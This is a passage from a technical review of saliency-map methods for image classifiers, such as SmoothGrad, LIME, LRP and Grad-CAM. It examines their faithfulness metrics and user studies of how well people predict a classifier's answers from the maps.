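The meaning of the averaged map depends on whether the software keeps the gradients' signs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that the signed average estimates the exact gradient of a smoothed model, whose output is the original network's average output over noisy copies of the input. If the software takes absolute values before averaging, the result isn't the gradient of any smoothed model. Suppose the gradients for a pixel in four copies are 5, −4, 6 and −3. The signed average is 1, but the average of the absolute values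 is 4.5. A pixel whose gradient is 1 in every copy would score 1 either way, so it would tie with the first pixel only if the software keeps the signs.

Even the signed version is faithful to the smoothed model, but not necessarily to the network that made the decision. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that the noise in a plain gradient map could accurately reflect how the network classifies. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still treats this question as unsettled.

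Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye. In a random sample of 200 images, they found SmoothGrad more coherent than plain gradients or integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps but tended to fail on plain backgrounds, where SmoothGrad helped most. Because a few pixels with extreme gradients could leave the rest of a heatmap almost black, they capped the scores at the 99th percentile.

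SmoothGrad did less well in a test that removes pixels. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) used a procedure called remove-and-retrain, which deletes the highest-ranked pixels from every image in a dataset, trains a new classifier on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Lower accuracy indicates a better map, because it suggests that the deleted pixels held information the classifier needs. SmoothGrad did no better than a single gradient map, and sometimes did worse, although it took far more computation.

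Two variants did much better. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each gradient before averaging, and VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies between copies. VarGrad's success is evidence against the idea that the fluctuations are meaningless, because it maps those fluctuations. Perhaps the gradient fluctuates most at the pixels the network uses. However, the test has a weakness because the positions of the missing pixels can themselves give the new classifier a clue, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes.

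### Filtering out the fine detail

A Fourier transform separates a saliency map into high spatial frequencies, which capture rapid changes in score from pixel to pixel, and low ones, which capture slow changes across the picture. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) found that gradient-based maps contain much more high-frequency variation than maps from masking methods such as RISE. Their method, FORGrad, removes frequencies above a cut-off from the gradient and then computes the map as usual.

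Muzellec and colleagues trace much of the high-frequency variation to max-pooling, which shrinks a feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small block. If a block contains 3, 5, 1 and 2, max-pooling sends a backward signal of 8 entirely to the position of the 5, whereas average pooling would send 2 to each position. Across many blocks, max-pooling leaves a checkerboard-like pattern. They found similar high-frequency variation in an untrained ResNet-50, and much less when they replaced max-pooling with average pooling.

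The pattern therefore comes from the network's design, not from what it learned. The gradient is still correct, because a tiny change to the 3, the 1 or the 2 in the example has no effect on the output.

Muzellec and colleagues measured faithfulness as the insertion score minus the deletion score. For each network and method, they tried a range of cut-offs on 1,280 ImageNet photographs and chose the one with the highest faithfulness. They then tested the filtered maps on 1,280 other photographs. These are the results for ResNet-50:

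| Method | Original | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Gradient × input | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | not filtered |
| RISE | 0.41 | not filtered |

Reducing the detail in the gradient maps made several of them perform as well as Grad-CAM or better. Filtered SmoothGrad came fairly close to RISE and took 48 seconds for 100 images, while RISE took 626 seconds. The filter helped less on a vision transformer, which has no max-pooling, and it didn't change which methods passed the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues.

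The improvement from filtering depends on the measure. Muzellec and colleagues also computed a fidelity score by hiding random sets of pixels and checking whether the class score fell more when the hidden pixels had high saliency. Filtering lowered the fidelity score from 0.40 to 0.39 for plain gradients and from 0.45 to 0.44 for SmoothGrad. They argue that this measure is biased towards high-frequency maps, because scattered random maps got 0.31 and smooth random maps got 0.14. The insertion and deletion score was not biased towards smooth maps, since smooth random maps got −0.018 and scattered ones got 0.041.

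This control rules out only the simplest kind of bias. A smooth blob in a random place contains no information, so it may score badly even if insertion is biased towards smooth maps. With such a bias, smoothing could still raise the score of a speckled gradient map that highlights roughly the right location. Muzellec and colleagues also chose the cut-off to maximise the same score, so an increase was to be expected.

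In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), blurring saliency maps improved their scores on the remove-and-retrain test in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved their scores in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a similar test that fills in the removed pixels from their surroundings and needs no retraining. Blurring a finished map can't add information about the network, because the filter uses only the map. These tests therefore seem to reward smoothness for its own sake, or at least maps whose useful part is the general location they highlight.

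A user may not have to choose a single level of detail. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2025) uses a wavelet transform, which splits a picture into patterns of different sizes and records where each one is. The method computes the gradient for each pattern instead of each pixel. In a picture of an elephant, an ordinary heatmap can only show that the trunk and ears mattered, while this method shows separately how much the network relied on coarse edges, contours and fine skin texture around them.

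### Training the network to give cleaner maps

Researchers can also change the network itself. Chalasani and colleagues had found that adversarial training makes maps sparser. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi ask in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* whether adversarial training also makes maps more stable, and whether smoothing inside the network helps.

They begin with a network of one layer, $f(x)=H(w\cdot x)$, whose gradient is $H'(w\cdot x)\,w$. When the image changes from $x$ to $x'$, only the factor $H'$ changes. It changes by at most the largest value of $|H''|$ multiplied by the change in $w\cdot x$, which is at most $\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert x'-x\rVert$. Therefore

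$$\lVert\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\rVert\;\le\;\sup|H''|\;\lVert w\rVert^2\;\lVert x'-x\rVert.$$

The map is stable if the function has little curvature and the weights are small. This suggests that smoother networks will give more stable maps, but it doesn't prove this for real image classifiers, because they have many layers and ReLU has a corner where $H''$ does not exist.

Bhusal and colleagues trained three versions of each network:

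- one with ordinary training
- one with adversarial training
- one with adversarial training and a smoothing block after the first layer or group of layers

The smoothing block blurs the feature maps $A$ with a small Gaussian filter $\mathcal G_\sigma$, mixes the blurred maps using learned weights, and adds the result to the originals:

$$\mathrm{SmoothBlock}(A)=A+\mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(\mathcal G_\sigma(A)\big).$$

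They used pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST (28 by 28 pixels), colour photographs from CIFAR-10 (32 by 32), and photographs from ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes (224 by 224). Each cell of the table gives the results for ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with smoothing, in that order. The saliency maps are plain gradients, and the saliency measures cover 1,000 test images that all three versions classified correctly.

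| Images | Accuracy (%) | Sparsity (Gini index) | Instability (ROS) | Faithfulness (ROAD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9 / 79.9 / 80.3 | 0.54 / 0.74 / 0.73 | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 | 0.22 / 0.21 / 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9 / 80.5 / 80.8 | 0.49 / 0.68 / 0.67 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 | 0.20 / 0.23 / 0.24 |
| ImageNette | 96.3 / 70.8 / 66.6 | 0.51 / 0.53 / 0.54 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 | 0.13 / 0.13 / 0.19 |

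Adversarial training made the maps much sparser on the tiny images of Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 but hardly did so on ImageNette. This may be because the training was weaker on ImageNette. The adversarial changes could alter each pixel by up to a tenth of the brightness range on the first two datasets, but the limit on ImageNette was about 25 times smaller. Accuracy on ImageNette still fell by more than 25 points. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) also reports lower ordinary accuracy after adversarial training.

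The smoothing block barely changed sparsity, but it made the maps more stable, as measured by SSIM, when the researchers added noise to the images. Adversarial training alone had already made the maps more stable than ordinary training did.

Relative output stability, or ROS, gives a different picture. It compares the change in the map $\phi$ with the change in the network's class scores $z$, and takes the worst case among nearby images with the same predicted class:

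$$\mathrm{ROS}=\max_{x'}\frac{\big\lVert\big(\phi(x)-\phi(x')\big)/\phi(x)\big\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert z(x)-z(x')\rVert,\ \epsilon_{\min}\big)}.$$

Lower values are better. By this measure, adversarial training made the maps less stable on all three sets of images. The smoothing block recovered about two-thirds of the lost stability on Fashion-MNIST and four-fifths on ImageNette, but only a twentieth on CIFAR-10. The ordinary networks still had the best values in the table.

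This apparent trade-off between sparsity and stability may partly come from the ROS formula. Adversarial training makes a network's outputs steadier, which can make the denominator smaller. If a map changes by 1 and the class scores change by 0.5, ROS is 2, but if the scores change by only 0.4, ROS rises to 2.5. The numerator can also penalise sparse maps, because it divides each pixel's change by the pixel's original score. A nearly black pixel that goes from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as a 100 per cent change, even though the difference is invisible.

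Replacing the Gaussian filter with a median filter gave mixed results. On Fashion-MNIST, ROS for plain gradients fell to 10.01, better than with ordinary training, but ROS for integrated gradients rose to 11.94, compared with 9.19 for adversarial training alone. The paper also gives two values for integrated gradients on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian smoothing, 4.36 and 4.16. The ordinary network scored 4.25, so it is unclear whether the smoothed or the ordinary network was more stable.

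Smoothing did not reduce faithfulness for plain gradients, and on ImageNette it raised the ROAD score from 0.13 to 0.19. Since ROAD tends to favour blurred maps, some of that increase may come from smoothness alone. Smoothing lowered the ROAD score for integrated gradients on Fashion-MNIST from 0.31 to 0.28.

### What 65 graduate students thought of the maps

Bhusal and colleagues also showed plain gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. The pictures came from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each student saw 60 picture-map pairs in random order, without knowing which network had produced each map. They rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): that the explanation gave enough information to understand the model's decision, and that they trusted the classification based on the explanation.

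| Average rating | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

When the students saw all three maps side by side, 58 per cent chose the smoothed network's map as the easiest to understand, 27 per cent chose the adversarial network's and 15 per cent chose the ordinary network's. They often called the ordinary maps too noisy and the adversarial ones "sharper but incomplete".

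Most of the improvement came from adversarial training. Smoothing added 0.34 points for sufficiency and 0.06 for trust, and even the best maps were rated close to the neutral 3. The paper reports p-values as small as 10⁻⁴⁰ for these comparisons. With 65 students, a signed-rank test on one average difference per student could not give a value that small, so the test must have treated repeated ratings by the same student as independent.

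The smoothed maps had a slightly lower Gini index than the adversarial ones, so greater sparsity can't explain why the students preferred the smoothed maps. Their comments suggest they wanted the map to cover the object's structure without speckle. This preference is about plausibility, and it fits the idea that people like some tidiness but not the sparsest possible map.

The trust ratings are harder to interpret. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network was right 90.9 per cent of the time and the smoothed one 80.8 per cent, so the smoothed network made about twice as many mistakes even though its maps were rated better. Someone who used these maps to choose a classifier for normal photographs would probably choose the worse one. For images under adversarial attack, the same choice would be right, because the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 4.8 per cent and the smoothed network's to 53.9 per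 cent. But the students were judging maps of individual pictures, which gave them no direct way to know how accurate either network was.

The pictures also limit what we can learn from the ratings about pixel-level detail. A CIFAR-10 map has 32 by 32 scores, only a little over twice as many in each direction as a Grad-CAM map from VGG-16, and its pixels show as blocks when it is enlarged on a screen. The students saw no maps from ImageNette, whose pictures are large enough for fine lines and soft patches to look clearly different.

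Participants also did not have to do anything with the maps, so the study did not measure usefulness. The three maps came from three different networks, which may have relied on different parts of the picture. Researchers could isolate the effect of sharpness by showing people filtered and unfiltered maps from the same network and counting how often they correctly predict the network's answers.

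## Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and LIME tested on the same task

In an online experiment by Kares and colleagues, people used saliency maps to judge how well a real classifier worked. One group saw maps from Grad-CAM, another from guided backpropagation and a third from LIME. Before collecting data, the researchers registered a prediction that guided backpropagation would do best, both in people's ratings and in their performance, because they thought human perception favours edges over surfaces. They later found the literature on this more mixed and replaced the prediction with open questions. People performed best with Grad-CAM.

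### LIME: crisp outlines around coarse regions

LIME is a masking method that scores irregular segments of a picture. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a procedure that works like this for images:

1. Divide the photograph into segments, each made of neighbouring pixels that look alike.
2. Make many copies with a random set of segments greyed out, and record the class score of each copy.
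3. Choose a small number of segments that predict the score well, and fit a linear model to them.
4. Highlight the segments that raise the score.

The linear model $g$ is the one that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2.$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $z$ is a masked copy, $z'$ lists which segments are visible in $z$, and $f$ is the class score. The exponential gives more weight to copies closer to the original, where $D$ is the distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls as $D$ grows.

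Suppose a picture has two segments, a dog's head and the background. The score for "dog" is 0.9 with both visible, 0.8 with only the head, 0.3 with only the background and 0.2 with neither. The model $g = 0.2 + 0.6\,\text{head} + 0.1\,\text{background}$ fits all four scores exactly, so every pixel of the head gets 0.6 and every pixel of the background gets 0.1.

The outlines in a LIME map come from the segmentation step, which happens before the classifier is run on any of the copies. LIME's default segmentation algorithm is Quick-Shift, according to *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019). *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) treats segmentation as the step that defines which regions can have a score. A crisp line around the dog's head therefore shows that the colours change there, but it isn't evidence that the network treats the head as a unit.

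At its default settings, LIME has about the same resolution as Grad-CAM, although its hard edges make its maps look sharper. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) used those defaults, which are 50 segments and 1,000 masked copies. In a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, 50 segments cover about 1,000 pixels each on average, while a Grad-CAM cell on a ResNet-50 covers 1,024.

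Coarse regions can be enough to reveal a serious fault. For the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them, so it told wolves from huskies by the snow. They showed 27 people ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, first without maps and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. Some of this change may have come from seeing the pictures a second time, since no group saw them twice without maps.

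### What the participants did

Kares and colleagues recruited graduates in information or communication technology through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. About half had no experience with saliency maps. The final sample was 168 people, but the results tables list 166, and the paper does not explain the difference.

The classifier was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and the researchers picked 12 of its 1,000 classes at random. For each class, participants saw three photographs with their saliency maps and did two things:

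- They estimated the percentage of images in that class that the network would label correctly.
- They looked at six more images of the class and predicted which ones the network would label correctly.

The six images seem to have had no maps, since this part of the task was identical in all three groups. Participants therefore had to generalize about the network from three examples and apply what they learned to new images. This is harder than ordinary forward simulation, in which each input comes with its own explanation.

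Before starting, all participants read that a map highlighting an animal's distinctive features suggests the classifier is probably working well, and that a map highlighting something else may indicate poor performance. They had to answer a question about this correctly to take part. The rule is reasonable for a classifier that relies on snow, but it works less well for one that relies on the dog in every picture and confuses two similar breeds, or for one that gets the right answer from the background. In effect, the experiment tested how well people judge a classifier by how plausible its maps look.

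### How large the differences were

Here are the average results for each group. The figures for guided backpropagation and LIME add the reported differences to the Grad-CAM averages.

| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.08 | 20.28 | 21.31 |
| Wrong predictions about single images | 37% | 39% | 40% |

For the accuracy estimates, Grad-CAM led guided backpropagation by 2.20 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.16 to 4.24) and LIME by 3.23 points (1.33 to 5.13). For single images, only the difference between Grad-CAM and LIME was statistically significant. Guided backpropagation and LIME did not differ significantly on either task.

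These differences are small in practical terms. Each person made 72 predictions about single images, and people in the LIME group got about two more wrong, on average, than people in the Grad-CAM group. The differences look larger relative to how much people varied. The confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of about 5 points within each group, so Grad-CAM's lead in the accuracy estimates was about 0.4 standard deviations over guided backpropagation and 0.6 over LIME. If the errors were roughly normally distributed, a random person from the Grad-CAM group would beat one from the guided backpropagation group about 62 per cent of the time.

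Grad-CAM's lead over guided backpropagation is also uncertain. Its p-value was 0.03, which would not be significant after the usual correction for comparing three pairs of groups, although the lead over LIME would be. All the groups saw the same 12 classes, and the analysis averaged each person's results over them, so the confidence intervals account for variation between people but not between pictures. The methods might have ranked differently on another 12 classes.

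None of the ratings differed significantly between the groups. Satisfaction with the explanations averaged 3.98 on a five-point scale in the Grad-CAM group and was within about 0.1 of that in the other two. Trust in the maps and in the classifier was also nearly equal. User ratings alone would have given no reason to prefer Grad-CAM.

### No group without maps

The experiment had no group that saw only the photographs, so it can't show that any of the maps improved users' abilities, although the abstract says that Grad-CAM "improved users' abilities best". Colin and colleagues, whose study Müller reviews, did test people without maps and with maps unrelated to the AI.

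Kares and colleagues describe error rates of 37 to 40 per cent as only slightly better than chance, which is true if chance means 50 per cent. But a ResNet-50 labels about three-quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly. If the six images per class were typical, someone who ignored the maps and answered "correct" every time would have been wrong only about 25 per cent of the time, less often than the participants who used them. The paper doesn't report the share of these images that the network got right, so this is only a possibility.

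People's accuracy estimates could also improve without their getting better at telling good classes from bad ones. Suppose the true accuracy is 90 per cent for one class and 70 per cent for another. A person who answers 60 both times has an average error of 20 points, and a person who answers 80 both times has an average error of 10. The second person's error is half as large, although neither can tell the classes apart. So Grad-CAM could have reduced the error by making people more optimistic about a fairly good classifier. A blurry highlight in the middle of a photograph usually covers some of the object, and the instructions had told participants to take that as a good sign. Correlating each person's estimates with the true accuracies would show whether the maps helped them distinguish between classes.

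### Was it the blur?

Low resolution alone probably doesn't explain why people did better with Grad-CAM. LIME's regions are about as large as Grad-CAM's, yet the LIME group had the largest errors on both tasks.

The groups also saw different backgrounds behind the maps. Grad-CAM's colours lay over a clearly visible photograph, LIME's segments lay over a faint one, and the guided backpropagation maps had no photograph behind them. Kares and colleagues point out that seeing the map over the photograph saves people the effort of matching the two in their heads, so they put the original photograph directly above every map to limit the problem. They also suggest that the effect was probably small because people were equally satisfied with all three methods, but this is weak evidence, since satisfaction did not reflect the differences in performance either. Still, a visible background can't fully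 explain the results, because the LIME group did no better than the group with no background.

Other differences between the methods could also have affected the results. Guided backpropagation loses much of the class information that Grad-CAM keeps, and adding Grad-CAM to it had helped the workers tested by Selvaraju and colleagues. Grad-CAM was also shown in a range of colours, guided backpropagation in shades of grey, and LIME as segments that were either highlighted or not. A colour scale may make it easier for people to see what mattered most.

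The result still counts against the assumption that finer maps are more useful by default. Guided backpropagation scores single pixels, yet technically educated users did no better with it than with Grad-CAM's grid of 49 cells. But the experiment doesn't show that the same people would have done worse with a sharper version of Grad-CAM. CAMERAS or FG-CAM could produce sharper versions to compare with the original, with each map laid over the same visible photograph.

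### The automatic metrics favoured guided backpropagation

Kares and colleagues also scored the maps with seven automatic metrics. Insertion, deletion and monotonicity measure faithfulness. Monotonicity is the correlation between the pixels' saliency scores and the class probability as the pixels are restored to the image. Average sensitivity measures how much a map changes when the image changes slightly. The energy pointing game measures the share of the total saliency score that falls inside a box drawn around the object. Entropy and sparseness measure how concentrated the map is.

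| Metric | Better if | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | higher | **0.901** | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Deletion | lower | 0.127 | **0.069** | 0.128 |
| Monotonicity | higher | 0.734 | **0.830** | 0.486 |
| Average sensitivity | lower | 0.910 | 1.673 | **0.901** |
| Energy pointing game | higher | 0.39 | **0.44** | 0.41 |
| Entropy | lower | 10.49 | **9.30** | 10.11 |
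| Sparseness | lower, according to the paper | **0.428** | 0.808 | 0.556 |

By this count, guided backpropagation led on four metrics, Grad-CAM on two and LIME on one. The different results on deletion and insertion are unsurprising, since deletion may favour fine, scattered maps and insertion may favour smooth ones. *NObSP* (2026) avoids pixel-by-pixel deletion for class activation maps because the maps are too coarse for it, and warns that no single metric is neutral between families of methods.

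The metrics also don't assess whether a map shows why the network might choose a different class, which participants needed to know to predict its mistakes. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, criticise existing metrics for neglecting this kind of comparison between classes.

Based on their scores, Kares and colleagues suggest that guided backpropagation may suit regulatory audits and other uses where faithfulness matters most, though they call the evidence inconclusive. This seems like bad advice, because auditors need to know what the network has learned, and guided backpropagation failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test.

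### The sparseness scores point the other way

Kares and colleagues treat a low sparseness score as a sign of a concise map, which almost certainly reverses the metric's direction. They took the metric from Quantus, a software library for evaluating explanations. Its documentation defines sparseness as the Gini index of the absolute scores, with higher values being better. Chalasani and colleagues, who proposed the metric, also say that a higher value means a sparser map, as do *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) and the documentation of another toolkit, from deel-ai.

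Its own entropy figures support this. *BEExAI* (2024) gives the formula for this kind of entropy, in which $p_i$ is pixel $i$'s share of the map's total absolute score:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i.$$

For a map of four pixels, the entropy is 0 if one pixel holds the entire score and ln 4, or about 1.39, if all four have equal scores. Concentrated maps therefore have low entropy but a high Gini index, as *Finding the right XAI method* (2023) also notes. (The revised randomisation test sorts scores into bins first, so its entropy figures aren't comparable with these.)

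Guided backpropagation had the lowest entropy and the highest sparseness score, and Grad-CAM had the reverse. If low sparseness scores meant concise maps, guided backpropagation would be the most concise method by entropy and the least concise by sparseness. A map that spreads its score evenly over $m$ pixels has an entropy of $\ln m$, so the entropies can be converted to areas. For 224 by 224 pixel images, Grad-CAM's average entropy corresponds to a map spread evenly over about 72 per cent of the image, LIME's to 49 per cent and guided backpropagation's to 22 per cent.

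With the direction corrected, guided backpropagation leads on five of the seven metrics, and Grad-CAM leads only on insertion. This slightly widens the gap between the metrics and the users' performance.

### Which "counterintuitive" associations change

Kares and colleagues also checked, separately for each group, whether people made better accuracy estimates for classes whose maps scored well. They found 12 statistically significant associations and described many as counterintuitive. In the table below, "yes" means better scores went with smaller errors, "no" means they went with larger errors, and a dash means no significant association.

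| Metric | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | – | – | no |
| Deletion | – | yes | yes |
| Monotonicity | – | no | – |
| Average sensitivity | no | – | no |
| Energy pointing game | yes | yes | – |
| Entropy | no | yes | – |
| Sparseness, as the paper reads it | – | no | no |
| Sparseness, as the Gini index | – | yes | yes |

The correction changes two associations, those for sparseness with guided backpropagation and with LIME. The count goes from five expected and seven unexpected associations to seven expected and five unexpected. In the guided backpropagation group, a rise of 0.05 in the Gini index went with an error about 2.3 points smaller. (One passage in the paper places the unexpected entropy result in the guided backpropagation group, but the table of results and the discussion place it in the Grad-CAM group.)

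Both measures of concentration now show that people made better estimates with guided backpropagation when the fine lines covered less of the picture. With Grad-CAM, people did better when the map was more spread out, though only the entropy result was significant. This is possibly because a spread-out patch covers more of the object, which participants had learned to read as a good sign. Kares and colleagues had concluded that developers might have to choose between concise maps and maps that people understand. After the correction, only the entropy result for Grad-CAM supports that conclusion.

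Even the corrected associations are shaky. Each metric has only one value per class, so each association rests on 12 classes. The analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between classes, which probably makes the p-values too small. It also included 21 tests, apparently without correction for multiple comparisons. The class itself may explain some of the results. If the network does unusually badly on a class, people who expect a decent classifier will misjudge it whatever the maps look like. Cluttered photographs could also both cause the network's mistakes and scatter its maps.

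Among the guided backpropagation maps, sparser ones, as measured by the Gini index, were associated with better estimates. This pattern did not hold across the three methods, since Grad-CAM had the least sparse maps and produced the best estimates. A developer who used the index to choose between the methods would have picked guided backpropagation, which had the sparsest maps.

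## Predicting what a classifier will do from its maps

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its answers, including the wrong ones. Kares and colleagues had people judge how often a network was right. In five other experiments, people used maps to predict what a network would do with particular images or to work out what it relied on. Three of the five included both a coarse map and one that can show finer detail.

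### Layer-wise relevance propagation

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) used maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, a backpropagation-based method designed to show how much each pixel contributes to a decision. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*.

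LRP divides the class score among the pixels by passing it back through the network, layer by layer. The shares in every layer add up to the class score, as *What is relevant in a text document?* explains. A pixel with a positive share counts in favour of the class, and one with a negative share counts against it.

The simplest rule divides a unit's share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. An input's contribution is its activation multiplied by its weight. Suppose a unit has a share of 4 and its three inputs contributed 3, 1 and −3. The contributions add up to 1, so the inputs receive 12, 4 and −12. These shares still add up to 4, but two of them are large because the positive and negative contributions nearly cancelled. Over many layers, this can make the map noisy.

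Alqaraawi and colleagues used a version that handles positive and negative contributions separately. If $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$, and $R_j$ is unit $j$'s share, then

$$R_i=\sum_j\left(\alpha\,\frac{z^+_{ij}}{\sum_k z^+_{kj}}-\beta\,\frac{z^-_{ij}}{\sum_k z^-_{kj}}\right)R_j,\qquad \alpha-\beta=1.$$

With their settings, α = 2 and β = 1, the three inputs receive 6, 2 and −4. (FG-CAM's rule is the case α = 1, β = 0.)

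These maps trace contours in fine detail, but the detail may depend little on the class. Each backward step multiplies the shares by a matrix. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) reports that, with α = 2 and β = 1, the product of these matrices approaches one that gives the same pattern whatever shares it starts from. This also happened in the small guided backpropagation example, where the maps for "dog" and "truck" became almost identical after three layers. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) describes the α = 1 version as easy to read and reliable when tested by hiding parts of the image, but insensitive to randomised weights.

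### Cats and horses

Alqaraawi and colleagues asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a VGG-16 network would detect a cat or, in other trials, a horse in a photograph. For each of 14 test photographs, participants saw 12 similar photographs with the network's results: six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms. Half the participants also saw an LRP map beside each example. Nobody saw a map of the test photograph, so participants had to apply what they had learned from the examples.

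People with maps predicted 60.7 per cent of the results correctly, and people without them 55.1 per cent (p = 0.045). The difference is less than one photograph in 14. Some participants in both groups also saw bar charts of the network's class scores, which had no significant effect.

Even the higher figure is low for these photographs. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14, six correctly and four wrongly, so someone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71 per cent.

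Participants predicted the network's output well when it was right and badly when it was wrong. The results section gives average accuracies of 79.4 per cent for correct detections, 46.9 for false alarms and 36.7 for misses, but the conclusion gives 49.2 for false alarms and 43.8 for misses. Both sets make sense if the second covers only people who saw maps, since those figures, together with about 79 per cent for correct detections, produce that group's average of 60.7. People without maps would then have scored about 45 per cent on false alarms and 30 on misses, and the maps would have helped mostly with predicting misses.

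This would be a little surprising, because Alqaraawi and colleagues thought the maps for missed animals highlight so little that they are nearly useless. Perhaps a nearly blank map helps people recognise the kind of picture in which the network detects no evidence. This is a guess, because the test photographs included only four misses.

The maps affected what people noticed. Participants also listed features they thought the network was sensitive to. With maps, 83.9 per cent of the features listed were things a map could highlight on or near the animal, such as legs or a saddle, compared with 54.6 per cent without them. People without maps more often mentioned colour and background. The maps may therefore have drawn attention away from general properties such as contrast and lighting, which can affect a classifier but have no particular location.

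The experiment had no group with coarse maps, so it can't show whether the detail helped. The researchers had tried LIME in pilot studies and dropped it, partly because most pilot participants preferred LRP's sharper contours to LIME's patches. They didn't measure whether LRP worked better.

### Picture or caption?

In one experiment in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, the researchers had independent evidence of what each network relied on. They trained networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in pictures with a caption written across the bottom. For one network the caption always named the right class, and for others a random word replaced it in some or all of the pictures. They then tested the networks without captions and concluded that a network had mainly used the picture if its accuracy stayed high.

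Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each saw maps from one of two networks, one trained with correct captions and the other with random ones. For each class and each of two methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, a worker looked at four pictures with their maps, then rated how important the picture and the caption each were to the network on ten-point scales.

Workers could tell from the maps whether the picture or the caption mattered more to a network only 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. For the cab class, the picture mattered more to both networks, but workers rated the caption as more important for the network trained with correct captions and saw no clear difference for the other. The two methods' maps never both led workers to the right conclusion in the same case.

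The standard of correctness is approximate. A network that does well without captions can use the picture, but it might still have relied heavily on the caption when there was one, so some workers whom the researchers counted as wrong could have read the maps correctly.

Both methods score individual pixels, so fine resolution was not enough for this task. It probably wasn't necessary either, since a 7 by 7 grid can separate a caption from the picture above it. Lettering also has strong contrast, which can produce high integrated gradients scores whether or not the network depends on the words. But the experiment included no coarse maps and no group without maps, so it can't show that Grad-CAM would have done better.

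### Huskies, leaves and foxes

The largest of the five experiments, from 2022, did include coarse maps. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues recruited 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their checks. Each person saw five images with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, saliency maps, then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new images without maps. Each person did this three times.

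Withholding the maps during the test matters because a map can reveal the classifier's prediction. If a method always highlighted the top half of the image for one class and the bottom half for the other, people could score 100 per cent without understanding the classifier.

There were three tasks, each with about 240 people in eight groups:

- telling huskies from wolves, with a classifier that relied on the background, as in the LIME experiment
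- sorting leaves into two plant families that people cannot tell apart by overall shape
- telling kit foxes from red foxes, two ImageNet classes that a ResNet-50 often confused

In the husky and fox tasks, the classifier was wrong about half the images, so people who simply named the animal would score about 50 per cent. One group in each task saw no maps. Another saw maps of where people tend to look, which had nothing to do with the classifier. This group was a control for whether having something extra to look at made people pay more attention.

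Colin and colleagues define a method's usefulness as the accuracy of people trained with its maps divided by the accuracy of people trained without maps. For example, Grad-CAM scored 1.34 on huskies. The table gives the percentage accuracies, averaged over the three rounds. Results in bold are significantly better than those without maps.

| Maps during training | Smallest region scored | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
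|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Unrelated to the classifier | – | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Plain gradient | 1 pixel | 65.6 | **84.8** | 60.0 |
| Gradient × input | 1 pixel | 65.7 | 79.6 | 56.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 pixel | 71.1 | **83.4** | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 1 pixel | **74.0** | **85.0** | 55.6 |
| Sliding window | a tenth of the image's width | **74.9** | 82.6 | 55.4 |
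| Grad-CAM | one cell of the last feature map | **82.5** | 82.6 | 53.7 |

For huskies and wolves, people predicted the classifier's output best with the coarse maps. Grad-CAM beat the plain gradient by 17 percentage points, or between three and four of the 21 test images. For leaves, only pixel-level methods were significantly better than no maps.

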